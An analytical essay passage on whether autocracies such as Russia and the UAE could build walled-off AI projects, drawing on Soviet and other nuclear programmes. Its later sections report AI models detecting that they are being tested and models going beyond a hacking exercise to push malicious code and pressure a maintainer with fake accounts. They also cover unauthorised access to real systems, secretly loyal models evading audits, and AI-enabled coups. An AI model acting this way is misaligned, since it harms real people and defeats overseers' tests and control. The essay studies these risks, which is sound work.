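The Russian government has treated programmers much better than aerodynamics researchers, probably because programmers can easily find work abroad. It offered cheap mortgages and deferment from military service to IT specialists who stayed. In December 2022 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left that year and not returned. No comparable figure exists for AI researchers.

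Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, lost part of its business as well as staff. In 2023 its founder, Arkady Volozh, condemned the invasion of Ukraine. The next year its Dutch parent company sold the Russian operations for about $5 billion and kept some of the foreign ones, with more than a thousand employees. The parent company, now called Nebius, rents out computing power for AI, and in 2025 it signed a contract with Microsoft worth at least $17 billion.

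Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sberbank build the best-known Russian AI models. The United States banned sales of advanced AI chips to Russia in 2022. Some chips still arrive through other countries, but developers remain short of them. At a conference in September 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones, mainly because developers lacked computing power (Life.ru's *Греф: Российские ИИ отстают от китайских примерно на полгода* (2026)). He put China about six months behind the United States, which would leave Russia about a year behind.

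A month later Dmitry Solntsev, head of Sber's Siberian division, said the bank's GigaChat was only about a month behind DeepSeek's latest model, according to WEK's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026). Gref's estimate is more believable because it flatters his bank less, though it also helps him argue for more chips. BFM.ru (2026) reports that Alexander Krainov, Yandex's head of AI development, agreed with Gref about the difficulties.

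Sber released GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. According to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), it can work in the background for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. It can also take in a million tokens, or more than 2,000 pages, at once. Sber acknowledged in its announcement, relayed in CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026), that leading foreign models could already work this way. Experts consulted by Vedomosti (2026) estimated that the model cost 4–6 billion roubles, or roughly $50–70 million, to develop. Sber has published the model under an open licence, so foreign programmers can check its quality, as they can with many Chinese models.

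Putin also set up a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, after a conference the previous November. Its members include Gref, the former Yandex executive Tigran Khudaverdyan, the FSB's director and one of Putin's former bodyguards, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026). The commission coordinates ministries and regional governments but does not run a laboratory. The Kremlin's account of its first meeting, in May, ranked Sber's and Yandex's products among the best in the world. Four months later, both companies publicly admitted that they were behind. Vesti.ru (2026) reports that Putin replaced one of the commission's two chairmen in November.

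Russia has no known strategic enclave for AI comparable to the Soviet atomic project. It relies on a bank and an internet company that also have to serve customers. A new law gives the state more control over domestic models, according to Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). The FSB director's seat on the commission might help AI researchers find out what they may publish, but experts' assurances that their papers contained no secrets did not protect ITAM's scientists.

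### Abu Dhabi's foreign experts

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven monarchies in which only about one resident in ten is a citizen. Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of them, had few AI researchers of its own, so it hired most from abroad. The table shows its three main AI organisations.

| Organisation | Created | Who controls it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | 2019 | Abu Dhabi's government | Eric Xing, a Chinese-born professor from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh |
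| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | 2020 | A government research council | Najwa Aaraj, a Lebanese cryptographer with a doctorate from Princeton |
| G42, a technology company | 2018 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, its chairman, who is national security adviser and the president's brother | Peng Xiao, a Chinese-born engineer educated in the United States |

Foreign researchers are an extreme case of Liu's "weak experts", since they have no political following in the country and the government can end their right to live there. The ruling family can therefore appoint people for their ability and keep control through boards and budgets. It can also reward a few with citizenship, which Xiao has received. Since 2021, the law has allowed this only for people whom officials nominate.

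This approach has produced competent models quickly. In May 2025 TII released Falcon-H1, whose largest version has 34 billion weights, and reported that it matched models about twice its size. In September MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They reported that it scored 90.8% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils.

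Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed K2 Think's results. They found that its training data included some of the test problems. The developers had also used another model to help K2 Think choose the best of several answers, but had not done the same for the models they compared it with. In the Zurich group's tests, K2 Think did no better than other open models of similar size. The developers had built it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so its results owed much to work done in China.

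MBZUAI dealt with this dependence in January 2026 by releasing K2 Think V2, which has 70 billion weights and uses a base model the university trained itself. In the same month TII released Falcon-H1R, which has 7 billion weights, and reported a score of 88.1% on the 2024 AIME problems. These are good results for small models from institutions less than seven years old, but they do not put the Emirates at the frontier, because the leading American and Chinese laboratories had far larger models and already had nearly perfect scores on such school-level tests.

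### The price of hiring abroad

The Emirates depend on American permission for their most important equipment, advanced AI chips. Since 2023 exporters have needed a US government licence to send these chips there, largely because American officials feared that China would get access to them. To win the officials' trust, G42 removed equipment made by Huawei and sold its shares in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and Microsoft's president joined the board, which gave an American company a say in a firm chaired by the Emirati national security adviser.

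The wait continued even under a friendly American president. During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the two countries announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42. Six months later the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000, about a third of the company's proposed yearly share.

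Staff are also free to leave and work elsewhere. Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow helped to build TII's earlier Falcon models, the largest of which appeared in September 2023. By early 2024 they had raised $20 million for their own company, Adaptive ML, based in Paris and New York. Abu Dhabi kept the models but lost some of the people who knew best how to improve them. The university has reduced this risk by opening laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley, where it can employ researchers who do not want to move to the Gulf, although the monarchy has even less control over them.

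Foreigners pose another problem in secret work because they may remain loyal to their own countries. In the 2010s the Emirati government employed former American intelligence officers in a hacking unit called Project Raven. One of them, Lori Stroud, told Reuters in 2019 that she had turned against the unit after learning that it was spying on Americans. She had no political base in Abu Dhabi, but she could still expose the operation once she was home. In 2021 three other Americans who had done similar work for an Emirati company agreed to pay nearly $1.7 million to settle criminal charges in the United States.

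## Whether an autocrat could wall off a competent AI project

The table compares six strategic enclaves: five nuclear weapons projects and the laboratory in Shenzhen that is trying to build a machine for printing advanced chips.

| | Soviet Union | China | Iraq | Libya | North Korea | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat the ruler felt | American atomic bombs | American nuclear threats, later the Soviet Union | Israel and Iran | United States | United States | American export controls |
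| Protector | Lavrenti Beria | Zhou Enlai and Nie Rongzhen | Saddam, then his son-in-law | None evident | The Kim family | Ding Xuexiang |
| Source of experts | Soviet physicists, some trained in Cambridge | Chinese scientists trained in the West, Soviet advisers | Iraqis, some trained in Britain | Few Libyans, many foreigners | Trained in the Soviet Union, later at home | Former ASML engineers, new graduates |
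| Means of control | Police supervisors, closed cities, prizes | Army control, purges | Arrests and threats | Very few | Closed borders, housing, medals | False names, cameras, bonuses |
| How the ruler checked success | Rival teams, stolen reports, a test | Tests | Scientists' own reports | Hardly at all | Tests and launches | Working chips, none so far |
| Borrowed knowledge | American bomb design | Soviet plants and training | American magnet method, German centrifuge designs | Pakistani centrifuges, Chinese bomb design | Soviet training, Pakistani technology | ASML parts and know-how |
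| Outcome | Bomb after 4 years | Bomb after 9 years | No bomb by 1991 | Gave up in 2003 | Successful test after 29 years | Prototype only |

All six rulers felt threatened from abroad and all six projects borrowed foreign knowledge, so neither fact can explain why the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean projects succeeded and the Iraqi and Libyan ones failed. In the three successes, the ruler supported the project for years, even through famine or economic ruin. The staff could make foreign designs work and had little chance of leaving for another employer. The ruler could also see the results for himself. Iraq had good physicists, but Saddam's interest came and went, and he could not tell whether his enrichment plants worked.

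Five finished projects are too few to show that any of these conditions is necessary, but they do suggest what an autocrat would need to wall off a competent frontier AI project.

### Chips, staff and borrowed models

Stalin reorganised the Soviet bomb project two weeks after Hiroshima. AI has advanced in many smaller steps, so a ruler may find it easier to put off moving money and engineers to it from other work.

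Giving an AI project first claim on resources will achieve less than it did for Stalin's atomic bomb project. A state with enough labour could mine its own uranium, but its factories cannot make the best AI chips without machines that only ASML sells. A ruler could take chips from his country's private companies and give them to the project, but this would weaken the companies without increasing the country's total supply.

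Staff are easier to find than they were for the bomb projects, at least in China, whose universities trained most of the people its AI laboratories employ. Smaller autocracies would have to hire abroad, as the Emirates do, and foreign staff can go home. AI researchers are also used to publishing under their own names and changing employers. A secret project would have to compensate them for giving up both, or force them to take part.

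An autocrat's greatest advantage in AI is the ability to borrow other developers' work. Libya had the plans for a tested nuclear bomb but could not use them, whereas published model weights are a finished product that a modestly skilled team with enough chips can run. A walled-off project could therefore start only some months behind the frontier, or closer with weights stolen from a leading laboratory. Improving a borrowed model takes much more skill than running it, so a ruler who wanted to stay near the frontier would still need able researchers.

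### Checking whether a system is loyal

A nuclear test settles whether a bomb works. Tests can also settle a good deal about an AI model, such as whether it can write a working program or break into a computer. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, distinguishes what a model can do from whether it would use its abilities harmfully. An autocrat needs to know both. He wants a system that will still obey him when nobody is watching it or when somebody else gives it different orders.

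Testers can learn this from a model's behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test transcript as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

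The experiment measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Some evidently do, because OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Reading what a model writes is not enough to detect awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internals of six open models and found a signal in each that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it recognised a test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. The models were small by current standards, and the signal may partly reflect differences in style between the test prompts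 and the ordinary ones. But Anthropic found something similar in a much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, which had significant awareness of being tested or graded and did not always put it into words.

According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing company Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release but could not properly evaluate its alignment, partly because the model was so aware of being tested.

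Asking a model directly can also mislead. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

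*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. An autocrat who asked his system whether it would ever act against him could get a reassuring answer that did not predict what it would do.

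Even investigators with good access can disagree about what they have seen. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested. A ruler would welcome the first explanation but be alarmed by the second.

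Better tests may reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment that none of the models examined could reliably distinguish from real use. To establish this, the testers had to compare it with records of real use. A secret system with a handful of users would produce few such records, and the people who understood the system well enough to design the test might be the ones the ruler wanted to check.

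### A product that could be used against the ruler

The physicists who built Stalin's bomb had no troops or aircraft, so they could not have done much with it themselves. But a sufficiently capable AI system could do the work of planners, hackers and eventually soldiers, so whoever controlled it might not need human supporters to seize power.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and cyberattack could help someone take over an autocracy as well as a democracy. They distinguish two ways of building a system to serve one person or a small group. A system with singular loyalty does so openly, while one with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else.

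In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson says he thinks a plotter could win with the secret loyalty of 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. He draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that coups succeed when each officer comes to believe that the others have already accepted the new leader. But Davidson thinks building hidden control into enough systems might prove too hard, because a real army would use hundreds of different ones in different equipment, and officers and contractors would inspect them.

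In a walled project, the chief engineer might try to make the AI system secretly loyal to himself. The project's protector may be the greater danger, because he already has political allies. Stalin's successors feared Beria enough to have him shot, although the bomb was of little use to him in a struggle inside the Kremlin. A powerful AI system would be much more useful to a protector who had sole access to it. The system might also pursue aims nobody meant to give it, in which case the ruler could lose control without anyone betraying him.

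Concentrating the work in one project makes a secret loyalty harder to find. Forethought argues that such a project would know far more than any outsider about creating and detecting loyalties. The project's own audits would be unreliable too, partly because the AI systems conducting them might share the loyalty. If several projects had similar abilities, a government could use one project's systems to monitor another's. China's competing laboratories could in principle give its leaders this check, but a single secret project would remove it.

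### Choosing between an able team and a loyal one

An invented example shows what this does to the ruler's choice of staff. Suppose an able team would succeed with probability 0.6 and betray him with probability 0.1. A loyal team would succeed with probability 0.2 and betray him with probability 0.01. If success is worth V to him and betrayal costs him C, he does better with the able team when

0.6V − 0.1C > 0.2V − 0.01C.

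This simplifies to C < (0.4/0.09)V, so the able team is the better choice only if the harm from betrayal is less than about 4.4 times the value of success. The table shows each team's expected value at several levels of harm, with success worth 1 and no project worth 0.

| Cost of betrayal | Able team | Loyal team | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.18 | Able team |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | Able team |
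| 10 | −0.40 | 0.10 | Loyal team |
| 25 | −1.90 | −0.05 | No project |

Stalin could have lost secrets and time to a treacherous physicist, but having no bomb would have been much worse. A ruler betrayed by his AI team could lose his power and his life, so he might knowingly hire people who would probably fail, or do without the project.

Success may be worth more to an autocrat too. If he expects a foreign enemy with better AI to destroy him, then his survival depends on both the project's success and the team's loyalty, and the two could matter about equally to him. He would then choose the able team. How well he staffs an AI project may therefore depend on whether he fears a foreign government more than the people around him.

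He can also try to make the able team safer. If close supervision halved its chance of betrayal to 0.05 without affecting its work, the limit would rise from 4.4 to 10. If supervision also cut its chance of success to 0.4, the limit would be only 5, so he would gain little. Rules that stop teams from sharing what they learn, like those in Shenzhen, could easily reduce the chance of success in this way.

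The example assumes that the chance of betrayal stays the same throughout the project, but it would more likely rise towards the end. In the vizier model, the most competent adviser is the most dangerous because he knows best when he would gain from changing sides. The researchers who build an AI system would be the first to know when it had become powerful enough to use against the ruler.

### Whether machines could replace able people

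Forethought gives reasons to think that AI could remove the ruler's dilemma altogether. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders or serve a rival. AI workers loyal only to the ruler could be highly competent and would have no ambitions of their own. He would no longer have to accept bad work to stay safe, and could eventually replace even his closest allies.

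Autocrats may be well placed to bring this about. Davidson told AXRP that countries such as China and Russia are at very high risk because their leaders have already removed most of the restraints that an elected leader would have to overcome. A ruler who wanted police or military systems to obey him personally would face less opposition from judges and journalists. He could also use a war or another emergency to rush the systems into service.

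The hard part for an autocrat is getting the first AI system that is loyal to him. He needs skilled people to build it and skilled people to check that it obeys him rather than its builders, and he can do neither job himself. In experiments reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), a loyalty trained into a model mostly escaped outside audits, but checks of the training data caught it. An autocrat would therefore want inspectors with access to the training data, which the builders control. Those inspectors would have to be independent of the builders and nearly as skilled.

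Stalin's committee managed its experts partly by giving two factories the same task and comparing their machines. A ruler could likewise employ two AI teams and have each examine the other's work. The committee could measure how well a pump worked, but neither AI team could prove that its system had no hidden loyalty, and each would have a reason to accuse the other.

A Forethought report recommends several precautions to protect society from leaders, among others. Different teams can handle different stages of development, and several people can review all the code. The project can also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, so that any later change is detectable. An autocrat could impose these measures on his staff and exempt himself, but he would still need a larger number of able people than he would without them.

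If he used AI to watch the staff, he would have to decide how suspicious it should be. The University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* describes research by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, who point out that any system for finding threats involves this choice. A strict setting catches many innocent people, but a lenient one misses real opponents. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five people in a project of 1,000 are disloyal, and that the system flags 90% of disloyal people and 5% of loyal ones. It would flag about 54 people, of whom about 50 would be innocent. The ruler could ignore the warnings and gain nothing from the system, or arrest everyone it flagged, losing about a twentieth of his staff and frightening the rest.

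### How few people might be enough

AI does a growing share of AI research, so a ruler has to trust fewer people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set a target of fully automating this research by 2028. A smaller group should be less likely to include a traitor. If each researcher independently had a 0.1% chance of plotting against the ruler, the chance of at least one plotter would be about 63% among 1,000 researchers and 2% among 20.

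An autocrat could also spend years getting to know twenty AI researchers personally, though he is unlikely to have worked with a thousand. That familiarity may matter, because leaders in Chinese provincial politics seem able to promote talented subordinates safely when they have worked with them before.

But each of the twenty would have far more power. A plotter among a thousand researchers has to get changes past colleagues who review his work, while one among twenty might control a whole stage of training. A foreign intelligence service would also have fewer people to bribe or threaten. Automation therefore lowers the chance that somebody in the project is disloyal but raises the damage that one disloyal person could do, so the expected damage from betrayal in the team-choice example could rise or fall.

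The AI systems that take over the research must be loyal to the ruler. Forethought describes how a leader of an AI project could make one generation of systems secretly loyal and have it pass the loyalty on to every later generation. If the last human team did this before AI systems replaced it, the ruler might think he no longer depended on able people and never learn that he still did. Davidson strongly expects such loyalties to become technically possible before AI systems can deceive their developers on their own initiative. A developer can train a system to pass known tests, but a system acting alone would have to work out how to pass them.

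The researchers would also expect loyal machines to make them expendable, which would give them reasons to work slowly, escape, or build some protection for themselves into the system. The ruler could promise them pensions and safety, but they would know he could break the promise once he no longer needed anyone's help. The purge at Plant 221 likewise came only after China had its hydrogen bomb.

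A ruler without good researchers could try to buy loyal systems abroad. Davidson worries that China will eventually develop powerful AI and sell access to other autocracies. The buyer would then have to trust Chinese engineers and the Chinese government, and would be even less able than either of them to inspect the systems.

Singular loyalty may therefore eventually free an autocrat from relying on able people, but until then it makes him depend more heavily on a few of them. It is unclear how long this period would last. If automation went from partial to complete within months, the team might have little time to organise. If it took years, the ruler would face the usual choice between able and loyal staff, but with much more at stake.

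### Secrecy and safety

A project can be competent without being careful. At Mayak, managers met Stalin's deadlines at the expense of their workers' health.

An autocrat would have a better reason to be careful with AI, since a system that escaped control could threaten him personally. He would probably care much more about whether it obeyed him than about whether it harmed anyone else. Even to find out whether it obeyed him, he would have to rely on people who might be afraid to report a problem. Iraqi scientists hid a missed deadline from Saddam for as long as they could. An AI researcher who reported that a system could not yet be trusted would also be asking for a delay, and might have no conclusive proof.

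Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case against secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He was writing about American companies and expected their leaders to keep such a system secret for some months while using it to build stronger ones.

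He argues that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to work out whether the system is aligned, meaning that it has the goals and limits its makers intended. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. These decision-makers would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak. He also thinks they would want to believe that they had not been taking huge risks.

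Some failures would be easy to notice and correct, but a system with the wrong goals might try to stop anyone from noticing. Once such a system was more capable than its makers and had wide permissions, a single such failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects hurried and largely automated development to produce at least a few such failures. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system that is misaligned while the people in charge think it is aligned.

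He once believed that openness would make AI more dangerous by encouraging rivals to race. He changed his mind because he thinks they will race almost as hard anyway, and because secrecy mainly hides the work from people who should know about it. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from Soviet spies.

Kokotajlo wants companies to report what their best internal systems can do, publish their reasons for thinking the systems safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public. He would also have them give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models, but not publish the weights of the most dangerous ones. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into looking for problems.

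The case is stronger for an autocracy than for the companies he had in mind. An American researcher who thinks his employer is reckless can resign and talk to a journalist. A researcher in an autocrat's closed project might go to prison for that, and the threat that stops leaks would also keep warnings from reaching the ruler.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to the claim that outsiders find things insiders miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, in which the company found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth case, which came to light only because staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. METR itself did not find the incident, but preparing for its review made Anthropic look again. The company then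 searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Disclosure had other effects. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Outside experts could also compare what had gone wrong at different organisations. Ciaran Martin, founder of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. A walled-off project could keep repeating the same failure without learning that others had already had it.

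Openness did not prevent these incidents, and one of them happened during a government institute's safety testing. Secrecy also has some advantages. Forethought concedes that a single central project could protect its model weights better, invest more in safety and reduce the pressure to race. A ruler with no domestic competitors could in principle develop AI slowly, but autocrats have usually set up strategic enclaves because they felt threatened from abroad, and a ruler who feels threatened is unlikely to go slowly.

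Fear of the technology might slow an autocrat down. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that even a one-in-twenty chance of helping a hostile AI take over should deter a company head who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that anyone willing to deploy the system has already accepted that risk, though he agreed that plotters might have to spread the system faster. An autocrat who expects to be executed if he loses power has less to lose than a company head, and may accept worse odds.

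### Taking over a laboratory that already works

An autocrat could let private laboratories compete for staff and customers, then seize one when its system becomes valuable enough, rather than wall off a project from the start. Stalin had to find able people and secure their loyalty at the same time. With a later takeover, the laboratories would recruit able people and customers would test their work, and the ruler would have to worry about loyalty only after seizing the laboratory.

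Among autocracies, only China has laboratories close enough to the frontier to make walling off a project attractive. Its government already holds some researchers' passports and can block foreign investment. Foreign programmers and paying customers would already have tried the models, so the government would not need to rely on a protector's account of how good they were.

Seizing a company is easier than keeping it competent. In Angola, the nationalised industries run by political appointees never recovered, but the oil company kept many of its experienced staff and prospered. A ruler who put loyal officials in charge of an AI laboratory could still use its current model, but it would soon be out of date. If he left the old managers in place, he would again depend on able people whom he had reason to distrust and who now had a grievance.

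An autocrat who took over an AI laboratory would also inherit any loyalties its system already had. Retraining can change known behaviour, such as the censorship in DeepSeek's R1, but showing that no hidden instruction remained would be much harder. The people best able to look for one would be the laboratory's former owners and their staff.

The timing would be difficult. If the ruler acted early, he would lose the competition that made the laboratory good, and other laboratories might move abroad before he reached them. If he waited too long, the company's leaders might be strong enough to resist. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a government tries to break up an AI company that has already built a large robot workforce, and its chief executive orders the robots to make drones and overthrows the government. A ruler who controlled the police, the data centres and the electricity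 supply would presumably act well before then.

Automating AI research makes a laboratory more tempting for an autocrat to seize. A laboratory that depends on its researchers can lose most of its value if they resign or stop cooperating. If AI systems do nearly all the research, the value lies in weights and chips, which soldiers can guard. The ruler would then need only enough skilled people to operate the system and find out whom it obeys.
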